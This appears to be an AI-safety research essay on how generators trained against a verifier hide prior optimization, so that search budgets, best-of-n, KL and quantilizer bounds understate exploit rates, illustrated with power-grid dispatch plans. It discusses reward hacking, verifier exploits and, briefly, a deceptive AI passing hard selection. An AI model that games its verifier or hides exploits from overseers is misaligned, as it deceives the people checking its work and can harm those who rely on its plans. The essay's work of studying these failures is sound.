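# Hidden optimization in proposal generators and the limits of counting search steps

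## What does a search budget count, and what can it miss?

Many schemes for using a powerful AI system safely have one component propose things such as answers, programs, proofs or plans, and another check each proposal before anyone acts on it. The checker is rarely perfect, and a strong enough search tends to find proposals that pass because of the checker's mistakes. To reduce this risk, designers often set a *search budget*, which limits either the number of candidates per decision or how far the selected proposals can differ statistically from what the proposing component would have produced anyway.

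A search budget counts only the steps taken after counting starts. The proposal generator may itself be the product of a long earlier search against the same checker, and the budget does not include those earlier steps.

### Proposing and checking

The most ambitious version of this arrangement is called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) describes a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA that would build such a "gatekeeper" around existing frontier models. One of the listed applications, real-time dispatch of electric power, is a convenient running example.

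Suppose the operator of a power grid needs a plan every evening for which stations will run the next day, at what output, and when the batteries will charge. A *generator*, meaning the model or process that proposes candidates, writes the plans. A *verifier*, meaning whatever scores or accepts candidates, runs each plan through a world model of the grid. It rejects plans that overload a line or leave demand unmet and scores the rest by cost. This score is the plan's *proxy score*. The designers want it to measure the plan's *true value*, which is how safely and cheaply the plan would run on the real grid.

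Now put one mistake into the world model. It overstates how fast a certain gas station can raise its output. A plan that leans on this station for the evening peak looks safe and cheap in the model, because it pays for no other reserve, and on the real grid it would leave a district dark. This plan is an *exploit*: a candidate that the verifier rates well because of the verifier's own error. Nobody has to intend it. A flawless proof would not catch it either, since the proof would be about the station in the model. (A verifier that was right about the real grid as well would leave no exploits to find, but that is a much stronger demand.)

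### Why more search finds more exploits

The simplest way to search is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from the generator and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The bounded search starts from a *base distribution* of candidates, which here is the generator's ordinary output before any selection.

Suppose one in a thousand plans from the base distribution relies on the gas station, and such plans always outscore the rest. A single draw gives the operator an exploit 0.1% of the time. With $n$ draws, the chance is $1-(1-0.001)^n$, which is 1.6% for 16 candidates and 63% for a thousand. The verifier and generator are the same in both cases, but the larger search has more chances to hit the error.

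Drawing more candidates also produces better honest plans, which compete for selection. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the upper tails of the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers. If the scores of incorrect answers are spread widely enough, incorrect answers come to dominate the highest scores, and drawing more candidates eventually makes the result worse. Otherwise, drawing more can keep improving the result.

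Robot experiments show both outcomes. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a fixed robot-control model propose up to 75 short action sequences at each decision. A physics simulator with deliberately planted errors gave each sequence a proxy score, weighting safety and task progress equally. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the selected sequence's average proxy score from 0.119 to 0.196, while its score in the accurate simulator fell from just above zero to just below.

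They also tested a rule that picks only actions with no predicted safety violation, using decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates. The rule picked an action that actually violated a constraint in 95 decisions when choosing among the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when choosing among all 75. No filter that relies on the same predictions can remove those cases, because the chosen actions were all predicted to be safe.

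Khattar and colleagues picked out the frying pan task because it shows the effect. Over all 60 of their task cases, pooled across three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed verifier, compared with 49.8% with a perfect one. Exploits therefore removed much of the benefit but did not reverse it. This is also a very clean test of the count, because the errors were only in the verifier and the control model stayed fixed, so it could not learn them.

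*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that refine their candidates over many rounds, executing the current plan after each round. On some problems, an early round found a plan that worked, and further search replaced it with one that failed. On two tasks, the paper could compare the two plans in 82 cases, and in all of them the world model gave the failing plan the lower predicted cost. The losses were not always large. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved at some point in the search.

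All this falls under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the extremal form, in which strong optimization pushes the search out of the range where proxy and target are correlated. In the adversarial form, an agent intelligently manipulates the proxy, and a rich enough search space is bound to contain candidates that do this.

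Demski and Garrabrant add that weak optimization may give no sign of either, so a verifier can look fine in light testing and fail under heavy search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study measuring how quality changes as a proxy is optimized harder, gives a similar warning. The researchers thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and expected that their curves might break down for stronger ones.

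On this view, capping the number of candidates looks like a sensible remedy. If exploits are rare in the base distribution, a short search will seldom reach one, and nobody has to know where the verifier's errors are. A *quantilizer* applies the same idea differently. It ranks a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no single overrated candidate is sure to win. Demski and Garrabrant find the method appealing because it requires only a distribution whose average error is small, but they then ask, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?"

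### Two generators, sixteen candidates each

Suppose the grid operator sets a budget of 16 plans per evening for each of two generators. Engineers built the first without using the verifier. They trained the second on a million of the verifier's verdicts, rewarding it whenever a plan scored well. Each generator submits 16 plans, so the log shows 16 for both.

The first generator still produces one exploit per thousand plans. Training on the verdicts will have made the second better at real dispatch, but it will also have rewarded every plan that relied on the gas station. This example assumes that one in ten of the second generator's plans now does so. That rate is invented, and the real effect of training is an empirical question. At that rate, the chance that its 16 candidates include at least one exploit is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. The first generator would need about 1,700 candidates to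 have the same chance.

Best-of-n can make any outcome at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For the untouched generator, this gives a useful ceiling of 1.6%. For the trained generator, the ceiling is 160%, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 100%.

Some designers state their budget as a divergence instead of a count, but this can also understate a large rise in exploits. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each kind of outcome, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training raised the probability of exploits from 0.001 to 0.1, a ratio of 100, which contributes 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46. It lowered the probability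 of ordinary plans from 0.999 to 0.9, which contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = −0.09. The total is about 0.37 nats, which is small for a hundredfold rise in exploits because KL divergence is an average and the probability of ordinary plans, which make up most of the distribution, changed little.

The table extends the calculation to the plan that wins the best-of-16. The calculation divides plans only into exploits and non-exploits, and assumes that an exploit wins whenever the 16 plans include one.

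| | Untouched generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates counted | 16 | 16 |
| Exploits in ordinary output | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that an exploit wins | 1.6% | 81% |
| Divergence of the winner from this generator's own output | 0.03 nats | 1.4 nats |
| Divergence of the winner from the untouched generator's output | 0.03 nats | 5.1 nats |

The last two rows of the right-hand column describe the same winning plans, measured from different starting points. An operator who measures from the trained generator reports 1.4 nats, and one who measures from the untouched generator reports 5.1. The second figure is larger than the sum of the 0.37 nats from training and the 1.4 from the search because the search concentrates on the plans that training had made more common. A modest amount of earlier selection can therefore have a much larger effect after a search than it seemed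 to have before one.

*Hidden optimization* is selection for high scores from a verifier that happened before the counted search began. "Hidden" means that the search budget doesn't count this selection, not that anyone is being deceptive.

### How earlier selection gets in

Training is the obvious way for optimization to enter a generator without being counted. When engineers train a generator to produce at once what a search would have found, machine-learning researchers call this *amortization*, and it is the purpose of many designs. In Dalrymple's programme, for example, the proof checker is meant to let AI systems test their outputs and iterate until they pass. Among the programme's candidate methods for training control policies, one keeps actions that the verifier would reject out of the training runs, and another uses the verifier's counterexamples as training data. These are reasonable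 ways to get a policy that passes, but they also mean that the policy has had long training against the verifier before anyone counts a candidate.

In such training, a model can improve while also exploiting the verifier more. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, includes a small simulated learning problem in which the verifier's acceptance rate and the hacked share rose together, while correctness eventually fell. A better verifier helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak training verifier with a strong one that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. With the strong verifier, training reward closely tracked the panel's scores, but on medical questions the panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the verifier newly credited.

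Repeated filtering does the same thing in small steps. Suppose the operator saves each evening's winning plan, and the engineers fine-tune the generator on the winners at the end of every month. After a year, the generator has been through twelve rounds of selection over 5,840 checked plans, but each evening's log entry shows a budget of only 16.

Developer tuning requires no training. The engineers try forty combinations of prompt, sampling temperature and model version, and deploy the one whose plans pass most often. The verifier's verdicts haven't changed the network's weights, but the engineers used them to choose the generator, and some of those passes may have come from the gas station.

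Pretraining data is the hardest route to see. The text a language model learned from, before it was ever used for this grid, might include the verifier's source code, its manual, a forum thread about a bug that lets bad schedules through, or an archive of plans that an earlier version accepted. The engineers have no record of verdicts that they could count in this case. Each AI component of Dalrymple's gatekeeper is built on pretrained frontier models, so it is hard to assume that these components start with no information about the verifier.

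### What the budget takes for granted

What must be true of the generator for a search budget to mean what it says?

Formal results on search usually make assumptions about what the budget counts and what it can miss. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that search a learned world model, and it bounds how much a planner can lose by trusting the model's flawed costs. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, a little more than doubling between 16 and a million. But the derivation assumes that the candidate set is independent of the model's errors. Jia and colleagues point out that their own planner breaks this condition because it adapts its samples to the scores as it goes, so they treat the results as predictions to test rather than guarantees. A generator trained on the verifier breaks the condition before the search starts.

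The arithmetic of the sixteen plans depends on the rate of exploits in the base distribution, not on whether the generator is independent of the verifier. An untouched generator could produce many exploits if it had learned from planning studies that took the gas station's ramp rate from the same wrong data sheet, and a trained generator could produce very few if the verdicts had mostly taught it honest dispatch. The verifier's scores can't be used to measure the rate, because an exploit is a plan that the verifier scores well. Independence still matters because it is a reason to believe that the rate is low without measuring it, but that reason doesn't apply to a generator selected on the verifier's scores.

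## What do best-of-n and quantilizer bounds guarantee?

The bounds that a search budget relies on limit how much the distribution of a generator's outputs can differ before and after selection. They don't depend on how the generator came to produce those outputs.

### The factor of n

A best-of-n search can return a particular plan only if at least one of its n draws produced that plan. Each draw produces it with the plan's base probability, p, and the chance that at least one draw does so is no more than the sum of the chances for each draw. So the search returns the plan with probability at most np. The same bound holds for a set of plans, such as all exploits, if p is the set's total base probability. It also holds for any verifier, even one built to give exploits the highest scores.

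Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case where no two candidates share a score. Let $F$ be the chance that a single draw scores at or below the plan in question, and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly below. The plan wins if all n draws score at or below it but not all of them score strictly below, which has probability

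$$F^n-(F^-)^n.$$

Since $F-F^-=p$, this factors into p times a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, which again gives the bound of np. The formula also shows that only plans near the top of the ranking gain a factor close to n. With 100 draws, a rare plan with the highest score becomes almost 100 times as likely, while a rare plan with a median score is almost never selected. Exploits get their scores from the verifier's errors, so they may well rank near the top, where the factor is largest.

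### The divergence bound

Researchers often describe the same search by its KL divergence from the base. To find it, replace each candidate's score by its percentile rank u, which for an ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, against a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of this ratio. Among winners log u averages −1/n, so the result is

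$$\log n+(n-1)\,\mathrm{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 100 candidates, this comes to 3.6 nats. The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same figure for any generator.

Many papers have quoted this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, assuming unique scores and a finite number of possible outputs. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The selected output's distribution cannot diverge from the base by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when n draws rarely repeat an output. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For 100 draws and a δ of one in a million, that is about 0.02 nats.

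Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality, by which merging or relabelling outcomes never increases a KL divergence. This proof allows ties and infinitely many outputs, provided that a winner with a given score is otherwise an ordinary draw with that score. The inequality also explains why 16 candidates gave only 0.03 and 1.4 nats in the earlier comparison of two generators, although the formula allows 1.8, because sorting plans into exploits and non-exploits discards every other difference between them.

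A KL limit is useful for some purposes. Beirami and colleagues want a small divergence because it implies that a model keeps most of its original abilities. Mroueh shows that it also limits how much the average proxy score can rise. If scores under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or 2.7σ for best-of-100. Both uses concern typical or average behaviour. Exploits are rare events, for which the factor of n and the KL bound give very different guarantees.

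### Quantilizers and unknown costs

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to pursue a goal that the designers know they have specified imperfectly. A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.

Suppose each action has a nonnegative cost that the proxy score leaves out. The expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost. Quantilizing multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q, whatever the costs are. According to MIRI's *New paper*, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

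Taylor also proved that no other selection procedure does better when the cost function is unknown. Suppose the designers know only that the base's expected cost is at most k, and let t be the largest factor by which a procedure raises any action's probability. The worst cost function the designers can't rule out puts the entire cost on that action, which makes the procedure's expected cost tk. To guarantee a cost of at most k/q, a procedure must therefore keep every action's probability at or below 1/q times its base value. The procedure with the highest average proxy score under that ceiling raises the top-ranked action to the ceiling, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the top fraction q of the base, so the procedure is a q-quantilizer.

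Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer can each raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of 100, but the quantilizer's picks score slightly higher on average. With normally distributed scores, they average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. The quantilizer also has the larger KL divergence, 4.6 nats against 3.6, even though both methods give the same guarantee on expected harm. KL divergence can therefore be a misleading guide to the guarantee, and so can the number of candidates. An operator who draws a thousand plans and picks at random among the best ten raises no plan's probability more than a hundredfold.

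### One exploit in a million

Suppose the grid operator's engineers correct the gas-fired plant's ramp rate, and the remaining errors in the world model produce one exploit per million plans. Best-of-100 makes an exploit at most 100 times as likely, so it returns one with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the designers state only a divergence limit of 3.6 nats and allow any procedure that respects it. Write a for the chance of an exploit after selection. Merging all plans into exploits and non-exploits cannot increase the divergence, so

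$$\mathrm{KL}\ \ge\ a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}\ \ge\ a\log\frac{1}{p}-\log 2.$$

The second step uses the fact that $a\log a+(1-a)\log(1-a)$ is never below −log 2, and drops a term that is never negative. Rearranging gives

$$a\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}=\frac{3.6+0.69}{13.8}\approx 31\%.$$

Solving the middle expression exactly gives 30.5%, so the shortcut loses little. A procedure can therefore stay within 3.6 nats of the base and still return an exploit almost one time in three, about 3,000 times as often as best-of-100 can. Best-of-100 uses its 3.6 nats to shift probability throughout the ranking, whereas the worst procedure uses all of them to make exploits more likely. A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.0004 nats to guarantee an exploit rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which leaves almost no room for useful search.

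The difference matters in practice because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't cap the increase in an output's probability at a factor of n. Beirami and colleagues note that its ideal solution multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A plan that the verifier badly overrates can therefore become far more than a hundred times as likely.

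### The same search after training

Next, the engineers train the generator on the verifier's verdicts, and exploits rise to 2% of its plans. (This figure is invented, like the earlier one in ten.) They leave the search unchanged. The table again assumes that exploits outscore all other plans.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| KL bound on the search | 3.6 nats | 3.6 nats |
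| Exploits in the base | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Ceiling from the factor of n | 1 in 10,000 | 200% |
| Chance that the 100 candidates contain an exploit | 1 in 10,000 | 87% |
| Chance that a 0.01-quantilizer picks an exploit | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |

The 87% is $1-0.98^{100}$. The quantilizer does even worse, because exploits now fill the whole of the top 1% from which it picks.

Every theorem still holds in the right-hand column. Best-of-100 makes exploits 43 times as likely as they are in the trained generator's ordinary output, and the quantilizer makes them 50 times as likely, both well within the permitted factor of 100. But the base no longer has a low expected cost. The theorems bound how much selection can multiply the base's expected cost, and they assume rather than prove that this cost is low to begin with.

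A designer could try to repair the guarantee by measuring from the generator as it was before training. This is straightforward because maximum likelihood ratios multiply. If training makes no output more than 20,000 times as likely, and the search makes no output more than 100 times as likely, the two together can make none more than two million times as likely. The actual increase in exploits, from one in a million to 87%, is a factor of 867,000. For exploits, training in effect does the work of a long search. Each plan from the trained generator is about as likely to be an exploit as the best of 20,000 plans from the old one, so the best of a hundred is about as likely to be one as the best of two million from the old generator.

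KL divergences don't combine like this, as the earlier comparison of two generators showed. With plans again sorted into exploits and non-exploits, training moved the generator 0.18 nats and the search moved the winners another 3.0, but the winners are 11.6 nats from the original generator. Write P for the original distribution, Q for the trained one and R for the winners. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{E}_{R}\!\left[\log\frac{Q}{P}\right].$$

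The last term and KL(Q‖P) both average the changes made by training, but the last term averages them over the winners and KL(Q‖P) over the trained generator's ordinary output. Exploits make up 87% of the winners and contribute 8.6 nats to the last term.

In extreme cases, small divergences between successive policies put no bound on the divergence across the whole chain. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example in which a trusted policy never takes a certain action, a base policy takes it with a tiny probability, and the final policy is identical to the base. The final policy's divergence from the base is zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base can be made as small as we like, but the final policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. This matters for any base that imitates trusted people, because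 imitation training usually makes only the trusted policy's divergence from the base small. Measuring the maximum probability ratio at each step would have exposed the problem between the trusted policy and the base, where the ratio is infinite because the base sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes.

### What the base has to be like

According to MIRI's summary of the paper, Taylor acknowledged that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution of actions, and that it works badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

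Repetition is a problem because the ceiling applies to each decision separately. If the operator runs best-of-100 every evening and each exploit causes harm independently, the risks add up to 3.6% over a year at the untrained rate. But some harms require a pattern, such as seven plans in a row that each draw a reservoir down a little too far. Seven separate selections can make a particular sequence of plans up to $100^7$ times as likely, so a base that made the sequence almost impossible no longer gives much protection.

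Averaging can hide the danger of extreme actions that occur in ordinary behavior. If these actions do great harm about as often as great good, their average value looks fine, but selection can multiply the harm without multiplying the good.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this requirement precisely. He treats true performance as the proxy reward plus an unknown remainder, and uses human demonstrations as the base. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the remainder averages at least −k over them, which means the demonstrators must mostly have got right whatever the designers left out of the proxy. If the remainder can be arbitrarily bad but never positive, a q-quantilizer performs at least as well as its average proxy reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

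Suppose an exploit on the grid causes a blackout costing a billion dollars. If one plan in a million is an exploit, k is \$1,000 per evening, and a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected loss of at most \$100,000 per evening. That risk may be worth taking if its plans save more than \$100,000 per evening in fuel. If 2% of plans are exploits, k is \$20 million and the bound is \$2 billion, twice the cost of the blackout.

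Carey also shows when quantilizing is the wrong choice. If the proxy can never overstate a plan's value by more than a modest amount, either taking the top-scoring action or imitating the demonstrators gives the best guarantee. If the proxy can overstate or understate the value by any amount, only imitation has any guarantee.

In three simulated tasks, Carey's experiments compared quantilizers with imitation and with agents trained to maximize a flawed proxy. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the trained agent leaned until it fell over. The trained agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. Compared with imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two was video pinball, the only task where the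 theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers there were neural networks trained on a few hundred human games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

Recent results on best-of-n depend on similar conditions. *Coverage* measures how well a generator's ordinary output already includes high-quality responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an ideal choice of n is optimal if coverage is very good, that it has no tight guarantee under more realistic coverage, and that a large n leads to reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines such hacking by a threshold beyond which more selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. The threshold depends on both the generator and the verifier, so a value of n that was safe before training may be far past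 the threshold afterwards.

Several of these papers propose safer selection rules. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* offers one whose performance provably does not degrade as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by how often a response wins pairwise comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains the principle most directly. A reward model is roughly accurate only on typical samples from the generator, so the method subtracts a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. This should work well against a one-in-a-million exploit. But once training has made exploits 2% of the output, they are typical, and a penalty fitted to the trained generator would be much less likely to single them out.

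### How much of the work the base does

Demski and Garrabrant asked where trusted distributions come from, and then how anyone would estimate the base's expected error in practice. Estimating it by sampling takes many samples when the errors are rare. To be 95% confident that no more than one plan in a million is an exploit, the grid operator would need to check about three million plans with something more reliable than the verifier and find no exploits.

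Most proposals for a trusted base distribution start from human behaviour. A generative model of human actions, prompted to continue as a good and competent person would, seems to supply one. Critics answer that the model may imitate someone less good than the prompt suggests, and that hard selection favours unusual outputs, which might include the work of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant expert. Defenders reply that quantilizers were never meant to make an unsafe distribution safe. The optimality theorem applies where a safe policy is easy to specify, its hidden costs are hard to describe, and mild selection is enough for the task.

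The deeper objection is that a base distribution good enough for the theorem must already do most of the optimization. Choosing from the top 1% of a distribution supplies about 6.6 bits of information, equivalent to fewer than seven yes-or-no choices. A one-day schedule that turns each of fifty power stations on or off every half hour contains 2,400 such choices, so nearly everything that makes the plan workable or dangerous has to come from the generator.

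How much this matters depends on the rate g at which the base produces a good enough plan and the rate p at which it produces an exploit. Finding a good plan takes about 1/g draws, and the chance of drawing an exploit along the way is at most p/g. If one plan in fifty is good enough and one in a million is an exploit, that chance is at most 1 in 20,000, which is a small risk for the benefit of selection. If good plans are ten times rarer than exploits, the search will usually draw several exploits before it draws a good plan, and no choice of n or q helps unless the verifier can tell them apart.

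So the objection is strongest for tasks well beyond what the base can ordinarily do, which are also the tasks people most want powerful AI for. There are also practical doubts. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI, a related idea, says that how to train such an AI is an open problem.

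Training the generator against the verifier is the obvious way to make good plans more common. Suppose it raises g from one in fifty to one in two, while p rises to 2%. The bound on the risk of an exploit then rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25, even though the operator needs two draws instead of fifty and the search looks 25 times safer by that count.

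## How much search does reinforcement learning store in a generator?

Reinforcement learning scores a generator's candidates and adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely, so one draw from the trained generator can replace a longer search. A short calculation gives the length of that search for an idealized version of this training. The calculation can be badly wrong for real training because it doesn't show which high-scoring candidates became more likely.

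### The penalty and its optimum

If training maximizes the score and nothing else, the best possible generator produces only the highest-scoring output, over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even with a flawless score. Engineers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base. Write π₀ for the base distribution, π for the trained generator's distribution, r(y) for the score of an output y, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

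$$\mathrm{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To find the optimum, define a target distribution that reweights the base by the exponential of the score,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

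$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum.

Each output's probability changes by a factor that depends only on its score. Korbak and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. Training is then one way to reach the target distribution, and sampling from the unmodified base model and discarding bad outputs is another, so it makes sense to express training as a number of tries.

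### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

A test suite or a proof checker gives a score of 1 or 0. The optimum then multiplies every accepted answer by the same large factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalizing. If the base passes with probability A, the optimal generator passes with probability

$$\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{A\,e^{1/\beta}+1-A}.$$

For a base that passes once in 1,000 tries, the trained generator's pass rate is 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. As β shrinks further, the probability of rejected answers approaches zero, while the accepted ones keep their relative probabilities. The limit is the base conditioned on acceptance, as Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. Rejection sampling, which draws from the base until an answer passes, gives exactly the same distribution. It takes 1/A draws on average, or 1,000 here.

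A generator trained to this limit therefore stores about 1,000 tries. Every accepted answer has become 1,000 times as likely, so the divergence from the base is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. No generator that always passes can have a smaller one. On accepted answers the base probability is A times π*, so any generator that produces only accepted answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{A}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

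The first term measures how much the generator had to change for its answers to pass the verifier. The second measures how much training has shifted probability among the accepted answers, which all get the same score from the verifier.

### Distilling a best-of-n search

With a graded score, the natural search to store is best-of-n. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a generator so that a single draw imitates the best of n draws from the original. They show that the best-of-n distribution is an optimum of the penalized objective when the score is the logarithm of a candidate's percentile rank and β is 1/(n−1), so a larger n corresponds to a weaker penalty. The result follows because the winner's percentile rank u has density $nu^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$.

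The imitation is only approximate in practice. In a text summarization experiment, Sessa and colleagues estimated each summary's rank by comparing it with 16 other samples. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. They found that training on a mixture of both directions brought the generator close to the best-of-8 distribution by either measure.

If the grid operator's engineers distilled a best-of-16 search perfectly, each plan from the new generator would be as good as the best of 16 plans from the old one. Picking the best of 16 new plans would then be equivalent to picking the best of 256 old ones, because the best of 16 group winners is the best of all 256. Repeating the distillation would multiply the count again.

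Training a generator to imitate its own accepted answers also stores search. Dai and Du note that for an accept-or-reject verifier, this has the same target as reinforcement learning with a very small β, but the two methods approximate it differently. Imitation tends to cover all the accepted answers it has seen but may leave some probability on failures, while reinforcement learning avoids failures but may drop some accepted answers. The two methods can therefore produce different mixtures of accepted answers from the same base generator and verifier.

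### Converting nats into candidates

Engineers who know only how far training has moved a generator can invert the best-of-n formula to estimate the equivalent number of candidates. For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so a divergence of KL nats corresponds to about $e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$ candidates, or 1.3 billion for 20 nats. If we compare with rejection sampling instead, the same 20 nats corresponds to 485 million tries. The two conversions always differ by a factor of about 2.7, which is small compared with the other errors in this method.

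Comparing reinforcement learning and best-of-n on one scale goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which plotted scores for both against divergence. According to Mroueh's summary of the results, the proxy score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence under both methods, while the true score eventually fell. Korbak and colleagues admitted that their Bayesian account did not explain the square-root relationship, which other researchers had also observed.

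Mroueh's square-root bound has since replaced part of this curve fitting. It limits the score at a given divergence, whatever the training algorithm. But we can't infer from it how much search that divergence represents, because training can increase divergence without raising the score at all.

The grid operator's generator might have twenty harmless habits of layout and wording, each appearing independently in half of its plans. Suppose training happens to put all twenty in every plan. Each change adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the original generator. The total is 13.9 nats, which converts to a search over almost three million candidates, even though the plans are no better and no more of them are exploits.

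Matching scores instead of divergences avoids this problem. If scores are normally distributed and the trained generator's average is 2.5 standard deviations above the base's, training raised the average score about as much as a best-of-100 search over the base's outputs would, regardless of the divergence in nats. This is a better estimate of how much search went into the score, though it still can't distinguish scores due to good plans from scores due to exploits.

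### The same perfect score with 1% or 100% exploits

Suppose a base generator answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time and gives a wrong answer that is still accepted, an exploit, 0.001% of the time. Exact conditioning multiplies both rates by 990, so 99% of the trained generator's answers are correct and 1% are exploits. This is the same ratio as among the base's accepted answers, so training has not made it worse. But a generator with a different ratio of correct answers to exploits can get the same perfect score.

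| Exploits among the trained generator's answers | Verifier's pass rate | Divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.91 nats |
| 1% (exact conditioning) | 100% | 6.90 nats |
| 50% | 100% | 8.52 nats |
| All | 100% | 11.51 nats |

The penalty favors the 1% mixture, but often only slightly. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried a penalty with β = 0.001. At that strength, producing only exploits would add 0.005 points to the penalty, compared with the full point earned for passing. For their main comparison of training algorithms, they followed two published recipes and dropped the penalty. Without it, all four rows of the table are equally good solutions.

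Equal divergence doesn't imply equal exploitation either. A second generator could give only correct answers, with its other 4.6 nats of divergence coming from layout. It and the generator in the last row would both be 11.5 nats from the base, so the conversion would give about 270,000 candidates for each.

### How a generator learns false acceptances

The mixture that real training reaches depends on how the generator learns. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin model training as a smooth climb toward a higher acceptance rate and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Under these assumptions, the share of exploits among accepted answers grows whenever the sum of two terms is positive.

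One term, hack bias, is never negative because exploits contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. For a given sensitivity of the generator to its weights, hack bias grows with that share. The other term, leakage, can be positive or negative, depending on whether the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct ones.

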